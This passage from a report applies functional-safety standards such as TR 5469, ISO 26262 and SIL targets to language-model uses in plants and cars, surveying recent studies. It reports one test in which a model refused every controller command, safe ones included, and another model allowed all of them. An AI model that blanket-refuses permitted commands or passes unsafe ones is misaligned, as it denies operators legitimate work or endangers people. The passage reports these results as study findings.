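| Writes code for the automatic shutdown | B1 |
| Closes the valves itself as the plant's protection against overpressure | A1 |
| Answers any question from anyone | None |

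The last row has no level because there is no safety function to relate the model to. The technology class also depends on how the model is used. A team might justify class II for a model that only chooses among twelve prewritten alarm responses, but the same model could remain in class III if it gives free-form advice.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) also rates applications rather than models. Its framework rates an application by the impact of a wrong output, which corresponds to severity, and by the model's autonomy, which corresponds to controllability. In this framework, exposure means how often and how widely people use the model, so the rating is not interchangeable with exposure in ISO 26262.

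### Proposals for industrial plants and machines

Researchers have recently proposed using language models for several roles in or near safety functions. The usage levels below come from applying TR 5469's definitions to each design.

In the most cautious role, the model is used only before the equipment runs. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), a language model helps turn the machinery standard ISO 13849 into formal rules, which deterministic software applies while the robot works. The model is therefore a development tool at level B1, and engineers can review the rules before anyone relies on them.

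*OperAItor* (2026) gives language models the plant operator's role. The models interpret alarms, plan a recovery and issue commands, while an independent safety system protects against specified hazardous conditions. This fits level C as long as the commands cannot disable that system and the plant doesn't rely on the models for risk reduction.

Someone still has to judge whether each command is suitable. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) evaluate proposed actions against a written profile of one plant, because a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous action. An action must pass every check on evidence, authority, procedure and predicted physical consequences. They state that a pass is not functional-safety certification. Their authority levels are easy to confuse with the usage levels in TR 5469 because both scales include an A2. A2 in *ADMITBench*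 allows limited autonomy, whereas A2 in TR 5469 rules out automatic decisions.

A language model could also do the judging. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested four models on 15 commands to industrial controllers, pairing each command with one safe and one unsafe machine state. For example, a machine can safely obey "set machine speed to 100 RPM" when its light curtain, a protective light-beam sensor, is clear, but not when something blocks the beam. Given only the command text, one model allowed every command, another refused them all, and none of the four could reliably tell the two states apart. When the models also received the rules and the machine's state, the best one judged the command correctly in both states for 13 of the 15 pairs, and the worst did so for none.

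Judging by its scores on the full set of 50 cases, the best model allowed one of the 33 unsafe commands. Even if the cases were representative, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is above the SIL 1 limit of one failure in 10 demands. A simple program that applied the rules got every case right, though the same rules had defined the correct answers. Where engineers can write such rules, they have little reason to use a language model. Taukoor and colleagues assume that the machine's interlocks work separately, so their models would be extra protection at level C. Without the interlocks, a model that allowed or blocked commands would be at A1.

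The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The advice is from their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), as quoted in the news report *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*.

### Proposals for cars

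Vision-language models also accept images, so developers could use one in place of the pedestrian detector. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, tested three of them on 1,000 daytime pictures from Boston. A fixed prompt defined the models' function by specifying which objects to list, and the choice of pictures gave them a narrow domain. But the output is a list without positions, such as "car, car, traffic light red", and the prompt excludes people on the pavement. An emergency braking system could not use such a list to determine whether anyone was in the car's path.

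Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that driving features with such models fall outside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because the standards offer little concrete guidance on verifying them. This gap is in the methods for assuring the model, so a carmaker can still use the usual method to rate a failure to detect a pedestrian.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, come closest to using the automotive grades (ASILs), although they assign none. They propose separate branches for camera and lidar inside one large model and compare these to the independent elements in ASIL decomposition. The branches then merge in shared layers, where one fault could affect both. Their implementation merges the data earlier, combining lidar with the camera image before a single network processes them. They leave verifying independence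 to future work, so the design does not yet justify a lower ASIL for either branch.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a car's planned path is safe. If the car braked automatically on that judgement, the monitor would be at A1. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of missing an unsafe path, which requires a risk target for the particular car. This limit does not prevent needless braking, because a monitor that called every path unsafe would meet it.

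### One flaw in many products

The main argument for assessing a general-purpose model itself, even if risk depends on the use, is that one flaw reaches every product built on the model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that driving systems can inherit a tendency to report objects that don't exist, which could cause needless braking. They can also inherit vulnerabilities to deliberate attack.

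Assessing each product separately can miss the combined risk from a model they share. Suppose 1,000 products use the same model, and each maker accepts a flaw expected to injure one person every 100 years. Together, the products would injure about ten people a year, but no single product's HARA would include that total.

Functional safety already has a way to assess a component before anyone knows the final product. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) points to the "safety element out of context" in ISO 26262, which a supplier can analyse independently of its use. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the equivalent under ISO 21448. The supplier documents the component's functional insufficiencies, their triggering conditions and its own assumptions about how the component will be used. The carmaker then checks whether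 those assumptions hold in the vehicle.

A language model's developer could give the chemical plant similar information:

- **An assumption about use**: the model receives the plant's current state from a reliable source. Taukoor and colleagues' results show why this matters.
- **A known insufficiency and its trigger**: the model tends to add defects when the code it receives already contains some, as Khlaaf and colleagues found with Codex.
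- **The model's identity and version**: the plant can find out whether two supposedly independent products share a model, and when an update requires new tests.

The third item matters if the plant uses one AI product to check another, because two products that share a model may miss the same dangerous recommendation.

This information can add causes to the plant's hazard analysis and help identify which tests to run, but it cannot supply an event's severity, exposure or controllability. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) similarly argues that companies can reuse security assumptions about a pre-trained model across products, but that the consequences differ for each product. The plant also cannot simply adopt the developer's error rate, because a model that answers 99% of general questions correctly may do much worse on this reactor's alarms. Only tests with those alarms can measure its error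 rate on them.
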